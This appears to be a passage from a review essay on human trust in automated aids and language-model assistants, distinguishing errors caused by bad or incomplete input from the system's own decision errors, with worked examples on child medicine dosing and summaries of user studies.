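After finding a wrong weight, a user should trust the calculator more than before on a child she has just weighed, because in this setup a calculator with bad recorded weights probably has a good rule. If she thought a calculator could have both faults or neither, a wrong weight would lower her trust in the recorded weights but barely change her trust in the rule. In both cases, she has no reason to start redoing the calculator's sums.

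The weight was wrong, but the rule could also be wrong in this case, so she should rerun the calculator with the correct weight and check that result too. She could easily stop looking after finding one mistake.

PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, a patient-safety trade article, argues that users tend to forget that a device's information may depend on data a person entered, but it offers no experiment to support this. A nurse who forgot about the input would blame the calculator for every wrong dose, and with calculator B she would be mistaken in 91% of those cases.

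### When the user supplies the input

In *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied a system that works on something its user has already handled. In their example, a pharmacist fills a bottle for a prescription of drug X. A camera-based aid then identifies the pills in the bottle and warns her if they don't match the prescription. Either the pharmacist or the aid can make a mistake, which gives five combinations.

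| Pharmacist fills the bottle with | Aid identifies the pills as | Result |
|---|---|---|
| X (right) | X (right) | Correct approval |
| X (right) | Y (wrong) | False alarm |
| Z (wrong) | Z (right) | Correct warning |
| Z (wrong) | Y (wrong) | Warning for the wrong reason |
| Z (wrong) | X (wrong) | False reassurance |

In the last combination, the two errors hide each other. The pharmacist has the wrong pills in the bottle, and the aid approves them because it misidentifies them as the right ones.

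The pharmacist is a story, and the actual participants were 35 students who did 60 rounds of a mental-rotation task. In each round they saw a picture of a three-dimensional object and had 15 seconds to find the same object, turned to a different angle, among five options. The aid then showed which object it had recognised in the option they picked. It was right in 70% of rounds and wrong in 20%. In the other 10% it showed the object they were looking for, whatever they had picked, which falsely reassured anyone who had picked wrongly. Participants then said whether their first choice was right, learned the answer and rated their trust in the aid.

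The paper compares the two combinations in which both the person and the aid were wrong:

| Average | Warning for the wrong reason | False reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Change in trust | −0.8 | −7.0 |
| Correct final answers | 62.7% | 24.2% |
| Seconds to give the final answer | 4.8 | 3.3 |

After false reassurance, people usually stuck with their mistake and were quick to do so. According to the abstract of *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction*, this combination lowered trust the most, followed by false alarms. In most of the combinations, wrong identifications lowered trust in the aid more than right ones raised it.

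The size of the difference in trust is uncertain because the paper reports it as 8.98 points, but its own averages differ by 6.2. False reassurance was also rare. Someone who got half of the first choices wrong would encounter it about three times in 60 rounds, and four participants never did.

It was reasonable for participants to accept the reassurance. Suppose half of a person's first choices are wrong. In 100 rounds, the aid would show the object she was looking for 40 times when she had picked correctly and 5 times when she hadn't, so the reassurance would be false only one time in nine.

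Both misidentifications are decision errors, because neither combination involves bad input in the sense used for the dose calculators. The aid's job is to report what is in the bottle, and a bottle of Z gives it accurate information about its contents. The experiment kept the quality of the aid's input constant and varied whether the aid erred. Participants' own mistakes determined whether the person had erred as well.

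Trust fell further when the final answer was wrong, whichever combination had come before it. If trust depended only on how well the aid recognised objects, the two mistakes should have lowered it by about the same amount. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how things turned out. Yang, Schemanske and Searle had reported the same bias in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), a study in which 75 people did a memory task with an automated aid and rated their trust after each of 40 trials.

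Outcome bias may not be the whole explanation. A pharmacist uses the aid to catch her mistakes, and an aid that mistakes Z for Y still warns her of one. For her purposes, only the false reassurance was a failure. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* notes that false alarms in pill dispensing may cause minor disruption, whereas misses could lead to dispensing errors. It also cites research in which false alarms typically reduced trust less than misses did. The ranking that Kim and colleagues found fits that pattern.

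Participants don't seem to have shared the blame with the aid. Their trust in it fell most when they had made the first mistake themselves and the aid failed to correct it. That failure could fairly count less against the aid than a false alarm on a correct choice. However, nobody asked participants whom they blamed, so this is an inference from a single rating of the aid.

### Blame for the expert and blame for the machine

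People do distinguish between person and machine when someone else makes a mistake and the machine corrects it. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) compares experiments in academic advising and medicine in which an expert sometimes made errors and, in some conditions, had support from an AI assistant. The expert's errors lowered trust in the expert but hardly affected trust in the AI, and they had no significant effect on trust in the two as a team. This pattern did not differ systematically between the two fields.

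A nurse needs to make this separation too, but the experiments made it easy because participants could see who had made the error, and the AI had done nothing wrong. When a patient's weight is wrong, the nurse usually sees only a wrong dose on the calculator's screen, with nothing to show who made the error. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), a related advising experiment, also analyses a modest sample of 157 people, of whom 109 were in the conditions with an AI, so a small loss of trust in the AI could have gone undetected.

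Outside the laboratory, observers sometimes assign blame differently. Axios' *In AI we trust* (2019) describes a patient who received the wrong medicine in 2016 because a pharmacist had picked a similarly named drug from a computer list. A nurse noticed the problem but gave the drug anyway. Axios presents the case as one of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. In this account, though, the computer listed the drugs correctly and the pharmacist gave it a bad input. The nurse's decision is more worrying, because it suggests that tracing an error may not prevent harm.

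### Telling people why an aid errs

Designers can tell users why a system might fail rather than leave them to work it out. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) tested this in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, which reports three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army base, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid also gave a verdict. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had been told why the aid might err. That explanation increased both their trust in the aid and their reliance on it.

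For the reliable aids, the extra trust corrected a mistake, because people had been ignoring good advice. But the explanation did not make any aid more accurate, and it raised trust and reliance even when the trust was unwarranted. A person who believes they know the only cause of an aid's errors has a reason to forgive them, whether that cause affects one slide in a hundred or one in three.

An explanation justifies extra trust if people can use it to recognise when the system will fail. If students learned that shadows confuse the aid, they should trust it less on shaded slides and more on the rest, so their average trust might not rise. An experimenter who records only a single trust score cannot tell whether students learned this or simply forgave the aid's errors. A general warning like Vicente and Matute's doesn't help people distinguish cases, because it gives no reason for the errors.

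Users also come up with their own excuses for a system's errors. In *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures*, more than 650 participants saw a system make a mistake in predicting either share prices or cryptocurrency prices. The researchers treated predicting cryptocurrency prices as the harder task. Trust after the mistake averaged 66.58 on the harder task and 63.24 on the easier one. This difference is defensible, since more of the errors on a harder task come from missing information or bad luck. But trust was also higher when the researchers called the system an AI (67.07) than when they called it an algorithm (62.65), which participants thought of as more mechanical and repetitive. The name made slightly more difference to trust than the difficulty of the task did, even though a name is poor evidence about the cause of an error.

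### Where the data came from

People affected by a decision are often better placed than the system's operator to notice bad input, because the input is about them. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, interviewed 21 people who rented out their homes to holidaymakers about a system that helps officials investigate reports of illegal holiday rentals. The system was based on one Amsterdam had planned.

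Four of the 21 interviewees mentioned the quality of the input data. One said that some houses might be listed with an old licence, because "databases can be outdated", and concluded that someone had to check. Interviewees often cited inaccurate data as a reason to keep a civil servant involved. Nine judged the decision-maker's integrity partly by where its data came from, and objected to sources such as camera footage recorded for another purpose.

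Yurrita and colleagues then ran an experiment with 223 participants, who read about a city using such a system. The researchers varied whether the AI decided alone or advised a civil servant, whether it calculated a probability or applied rules, and whether its data came from a public register or from doorbell and street cameras. Participants rated the decision-maker's ability, benevolence and integrity, which Mayer, Davis and Schoorman had proposed as the three grounds for trusting someone.

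Only the civil servant's involvement made a clear difference. It accounted for about 32% of the variation in perceived ability, 18% in benevolence and 24% in integrity. The effect on integrity was large, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance. The source of the data accounted for less than 1% of the variation in integrity (p = 0.1). People's view of rule-based systems may depend on the data source, but the evidence comes from another unplanned analysis, and its p-value of 0.04 is above the 0.007 threshold the researchers set for their main tests.

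The experiment compared a register with cameras, which varied how intrusive the data were but not how accurate, so its results are not evidence that people don't care about bad input. Street cameras might show more accurately than a register who is staying in a flat. The planned test of the data source also covered only integrity, while an out-of-date register would be more of a problem for ability. Participants also had no error to trace, because none of them learned that the system had made one.

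Worries about input may still have influenced the ratings indirectly. In the interviews, people wanted a civil servant partly to catch errors in the data. If the participants in the experiment thought the same, part of the higher rating for ability reflected a belief that someone would notice an old licence. That belief would be reasonable if the civil servant could check an independent source, but one who looks up the same register will only confirm the mistake.

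### Accuracy and "data quality" labels

Labeling systems before anyone uses them can also help people judge errors. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) gave 330 participants 30 decisions about skin cancer, loan applications and fake hotel reviews. Participants could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones, the "lemons", 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten were poor, depending on the group.

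Some participants saw no information about the systems. Others saw an accuracy score of about 65% or 90%, which was only partly informative, because a third of the poor systems also scored about 90%. Bayes' rule gives the value of a high score:

| Poor systems out of ten | Good systems among those scoring about 90% | Expected accuracy of a high scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 8 | 81% |
| 6 | 4 of 6 | 65% |
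| 9 | 1 of 4 | 34% |

The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time, so delegating to a high scorer helped in the first two markets and hurt in the third.

The scores helped people choose better systems but did not change how often they delegated. Participants who saw scores made about 1.2 more correct decisions out of ten than those who saw none when the pool had three poor systems, and about 0.8 more when it had six. With nine, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

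Participants without scores could have learned from their mistakes, because they found out after every decision whether it was correct. Even with three poor systems in the pool, 78% of the wrong answers from a randomly chosen system would come from a poor one, and with nine, 99% would. Yet these participants overestimated the number of poor systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and their estimates did not improve significantly over time. A nurse gets far less feedback, so she would struggle to estimate q and e.

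A separate group of 30 people saw both the accuracy score and a rating of "data quality", which together identified the good systems with certainty. Their pool contained nine poor systems and one good one, which was right 90% of the time. They almost always avoided the poor systems, but delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as explanations. Seeing nine poor systems could also have made people doubt the tenth, but the researchers did not test this by showing both labels to people with a better pool. The experiment recorded delegation and did not measure trust, so it can't show which explanation is right.

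"Data quality" in this study means how well a system generalises, or performs on cases beyond those used to test it. A system with a low rating might have learned from biased or unrepresentative data. The resulting mistakes are decision errors, like those of a dosing model trained almost entirely on adults. Both labels therefore concern the system's own error rate, not the input for the case at hand. Participants had to pass a test on the instructions, so most presumably understood the term. But a nurse who saw "data quality: high" beside a dose could easily take it to mean that somebody had checked the child's weight.

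## Incomplete requests and wrong answers in language-model assistants

Usually only the user checks what they type into a chatbot or other language-model assistant. Suppose a father asks an assistant how much of a medicine to give his three-year-old daughter. The correct dose is 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, but he doesn't mention her weight. The assistant replies "Give 140 milligrams", which would be right for a child who weighs 14 kilograms. His daughter weighs 18 kilograms and needs 180 milligrams. He asks again and includes her weight and the dosing rule, but the assistant still replies "Give 140 milligrams".

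The first answer is wrong because the request left out a fact, while the second is a decision error because the assistant had everything it needed. The replies are identical, so the father can't tell from them which kind of mistake occurred.

Unlike a dose calculator, the assistant could have asked for the weight. Incomplete requests count towards q, the rate of bad input in the dose-calculator formula. An assistant that asks for missing information lowers q, while one that guesses has a higher r, the error rate on bad input.

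### Why a guess reads like an answer

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests, which have more than one reading, from underspecified ones, which pose a clear problem but leave out facts needed to solve it. The competing readings of an ambiguous request are present in its wording, but nothing in the wording of an underspecified request marks the missing fact. If a user asks for a child's medicine dose without giving the child's weight, a model can assume a typical weight without mentioning it. It can generate a dose as easily from the average weight of a three-year-old as from a weight the user provided.

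In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested how incomplete questions affect deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. They first collected 176 cases in which a researcher's final question contained information missing from the first version. The missing information was most often a limit such as a time or place (45%), a precise technical term (37%) or a preference about the answer (33%). They then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing test sets and scored each answer against the complete question.

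In these tests, published in October 2026, the agents met the original need less well when questions were incomplete, especially when a limit or a technical term was missing. But the accuracy of their citations changed little. When all these details were removed, the share of cited documents that supported the agent's claims rose by 0.5 percentage points for an agent called DR Tulu and fell by 2.1 points for GPT-5.4, and neither change was statistically significant. A reader who checked the references would therefore find little wrong with a report that answered a different question. Wen and colleagues conclude that incomplete questions do not lead to more hallucination, meaning invented content, but they checked only cited claims from two of their three agents.

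The agents usually showed no sign of noticing the gap. When they did notice, they mostly stated an assumption and carried on. In three of four comparisons, those answers lost more quality than answers from agents that had noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents tend to notice the gaps that are hardest to fill. A stated assumption can still help the user. If the assistant had written "140 milligrams, assuming she weighs 14 kilograms", the father could have corrected the weight.

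Some gaps in a request are easier to notice than others. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested agents on incomplete tasks. A missing or vague goal cut the completion rate by 57 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to request information. When the constraints were missing instead, agents completed slightly more tasks than with full instructions, but every completed run failed the check on those constraints, a problem that the completion rate alone would not have revealed.

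### Clarifying the request and comparing the answers

A researcher can expose a hidden guess by filling the gap in several ways and comparing the answers. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, turned this idea into a method. One language model writes several clarified versions of a request, each supplying a possible missing detail. The model under test then answers each version repeatedly, and the researchers count answers with the same meaning as one. Finally, they split the variation in the answers into two parts:

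H(Y|X) = I(Y; C|X) + E[H(Y|X, C)]

Here X is the request, C is a clarification and Y is the answer. H is entropy, which is zero when the answer is always the same and one bit when two answers are equally likely. The first term on the right is the variation in the answer that comes from changing the clarification, so it measures doubt about the request. Hou and colleagues call this aleatoric uncertainty. The second term is the average variation that remains once the request is clear.

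Suppose the clarifications for the father's first request are "she weighs 14 kilograms" and "she weighs 18 kilograms", and the method treats both as equally likely.

| Case | Total | From the request | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight missing, model answers 140 for 14 kg and 180 for 18 kg | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Weight given, model answers 140 half the time and 180 half the time | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
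| Weight given, model always answers 140 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the father's second request. A model that makes the same mistake every time shows no variation, so this method misses the most consistent decision errors.

Hou and colleagues tested the method on 200 questions with gpt-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023. When GPT-4 wrote the clarifications, the first term ranked an ambiguous question above a clear one 72% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the other methods they tried on these questions scored about 55%. The figure rose to 90% when they used the clarifications that came with the questions, so much of the difficulty lay in working out what might be missing.

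Answering many versions of a request at every step would take an agent a lot of time and computation. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) instead had agents report two numbers at each step: their confidence in the next action and how incomplete the request seemed, from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (missing critical details). If the incompleteness score was 0.5 or higher, the agent had to ask the user for clarification.

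Matsnev removed details from half of the tasks in two simulated environments, a web shop and a household. The table shows how well five models detected the incomplete requests in June 2026. An agent that asked for clarification at random would be right about half the time.

| Model | Shop: incomplete requests detected | Shop: questions that were needed | Household: incomplete requests detected | Household: questions that were needed |
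|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11% | 27% | 48% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 70% | 55% | 93% | 59% |
| GLM-4.7 | 83% | 69% | 61% | 74% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 51% | 50% | 74% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26% | 25% | 73% | 71% |

Four of the five models detected more incomplete requests in household tasks than in shopping tasks. "Put a mug somewhere" obviously lacks a destination, while a shopping request without a colour still looks ordinary. Having the models report two numbers instead of a single confidence figure improved detection of incomplete requests for every model in shopping tasks and for four of the five in household tasks.

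Reporting a second number doesn't make the first one reliable. GPT-5.1's confidence in its actions exceeded its success rate in all five test environments. Average task success also fell slightly, from 28.6% with the simplest single-number method to 27.0% with two numbers. Matsnev thinks the extra reporting distracts models from the task, but the difference is small enough that chance could explain it.

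An agent may not need to ask the user for a missing fact if it can find the fact itself, for example by opening a folder. *LHAW* (2026), a method for removing details from long tasks, classifies such gaps as benign. In the terms used for the dose calculators, the agent can still have complete input when the request is incomplete.

### Judging whether the documents are sufficient

Many assistants search a collection of documents and pass the results to the language model with the question. If the answer is wrong, the search may have missed the relevant document, or the model may have misread it. Joren, Zhang and colleagues separated these cases in *Sufficient Context* (2024) by judging the documents before looking at the answer.

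Gemini 1.5 Pro receives a question and a set of documents, but not the correct answer, and judges whether the documents contain enough information for a definite answer. For example, if the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes enough if another sentence mentions his train journey from Paris to Marseille. This rating model was correct on 93% of 115 human-labelled cases. The model under test then answers the question using the same documents, and another model marks the answer as correct, wrong or a refusal to answer. This lets researchers compare the results for sufficient and insufficient documents.

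The larger models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) did well with sufficient documents, but with insufficient ones they often gave wrong answers instead of declining. Providing documents also made the models decline less often. Claude declined 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini's rate fell from 100% to 19%. Part of this fall is desirable, since the documents often contained the answer. These models are from 2024, so the rates are out of date, but the procedure would work just as well on newer ones.

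Models still correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient documents, sometimes because their training had covered the missing fact and sometimes because a yes-or-no question is easy to guess. Refusing all such questions would lose these correct answers. Joren and colleagues combined the rating with the model's own confidence to decide when it should answer. Among the questions the model answered, this raised the share of correct answers by up to 10%.

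The rating does not fully separate bad input from decision errors, because documents can be rated "sufficient" and still be false. A model that repeats a false statement from a document has received bad input, but it is grouped with a model that misread a true one. Joren and colleagues found both kinds of wrong answer among the sufficient cases and often had trouble determining the cause.

### When the assistant asks first

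Most experiments with users keep the question complete and vary whether the answer is right. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), for example, 199 people used a chatbot that gave each person correct answers half the time. Adding clarifying questions to this design would also show users when their requests were incomplete.

In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday plans with an assistant, such as buying a smart lock. Each task set fixed requirements, such as installation within a week, and left some preferences open, such as whether to install the lock oneself. The assistant asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences before answering, and answered the others immediately. Everyone received one answer that met all the requirements and two that each violated one requirement. These were decision errors, because the task stated the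 requirements. The instructions never warned participants that the assistant might be wrong.

Participants who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt that the assistant understood them better. They also spent less time on its answers, requested fewer changes and accepted more answers unchanged, including those that broke a requirement. Their general trust in the assistant did not change, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown the effect.

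Users were also more likely to accept an error in a part of the plan the assistant had asked about. For example, a user who has just said she wants a professional to fit the lock may not notice that the appointment is two weeks away.

Some of the extra acceptance is reasonable, since asking about a missing preference removes one reason for a bad answer. Asking doesn't lower e, the error rate on complete input, but participants checked less, as if it did. The answers were also tailored to their preferences, and people who like a plan have less reason to reread it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the questions from that of a better-fitting answer. Errors were hard to spot in any case. In a pilot with 21 people, six noticed a broken requirement and only one noticed a statement that contradicted its source.

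No experiment described here compares the two sources of error directly, although this one comes closest. A direct comparison would show people the same wrong answer after either an incomplete or a complete request, and measure their trust, reliance and perceived risk.

### Refusals and admissions of doubt

An assistant that lacks information can also decline to answer. In an experiment by Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, 599 people each judged 18 replies to general questions. Some replies were correct, some were deliberately false and, depending on the group, others were refusals with or without an explanation. The explanations attributed the refusals to the input, citing either too little relevant information or conflicting information. But the questions had known answers, and the researchers had scripted the refusals.

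Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false ones, and least with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. An explanation made refusals more acceptable when they were rare but not when they were frequent. Participants did not rate the assistant's answers as more accurate when it sometimes refused. Satisfaction is not the same as trust or reliance, and a false answer to a general-knowledge question does little harm, whereas a father asking about a dose might well prefer a refusal to a wrong answer.

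A milder option is to answer but express doubt. Nahar and colleagues cite an experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's confidence in a language model and their reliance on it. The father could not tell from such a phrase, or from a general warning, whether to supply his daughter's weight or check the multiplication.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports that highlighting the doubtful words in an answer can make people rate a model as less accurate and less useful, without making their confidence a better guide to whether they were right to rely on it.

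*PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that sets evidence beside each claim in an answer to a scholarly question, so that users can check it. The 26 participants trusted the language model less with this interface than with an ordinary one (p = 0.015), but their reliance on the model did not change significantly, perhaps partly because several were short of time and edited little of what it had written. With clarifying questions, by contrast, reliance changed but trust did not.

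References without that kind of detail can lead people to trust an answer too much. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites research in which people tended to trust answers with references even when the references were invented or irrelevant. Their trust typically fell once they checked the references and found them inaccurate. Checking references would not have exposed the problems in the reports that Wen and colleagues studied, because the references in those reports were mostly sound.

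### Incomplete answers

People's tolerance for incomplete answers seems to depend on the task. In *CRiDiT*, a September 2026 study by Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 15 people used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks while an observer secretly introduced flaws into some of its answers. Participants accepted incomplete answers on open-ended tasks but not errors where precision mattered, as in calculations, classification or citing sources. One participant wanted a risk analysis to be as complete as possible, but added, "I do not have the energy to read everything."

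These remarks are about incomplete output, not incomplete input. Someone who accepts a risk analysis that omits one risk might object strongly to one written without the company's accounts. An incomplete request can lead to an incomplete answer, but it can also lead to one that looks complete, like the answer of 140 milligrams.

The software in this study also could not distinguish poor answers caused by the participant's prompt from those caused by the chatbot's own errors. It kept running estimates of how trustworthy the chatbot was and how much the participant trusted it. When an incomplete or malformed prompt led to a poor answer, the software lowered its estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness.

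When a participant's estimated trust was too high, the software also displayed a warning that the system can make mistakes and that its output should be verified. When shown on its own, the warning left the estimate unchanged on 21 of 26 occasions. About 85% of the weight in the estimate came from whether participants accepted the chatbot's answers, so it measured reliance more than trust. The study had only 15 participants and no comparison group without warnings, so it can't show that warnings are useless. Still, its results resemble those of Vicente and Matute's third experiment, in which a general warning made no real difference while the AI was on.
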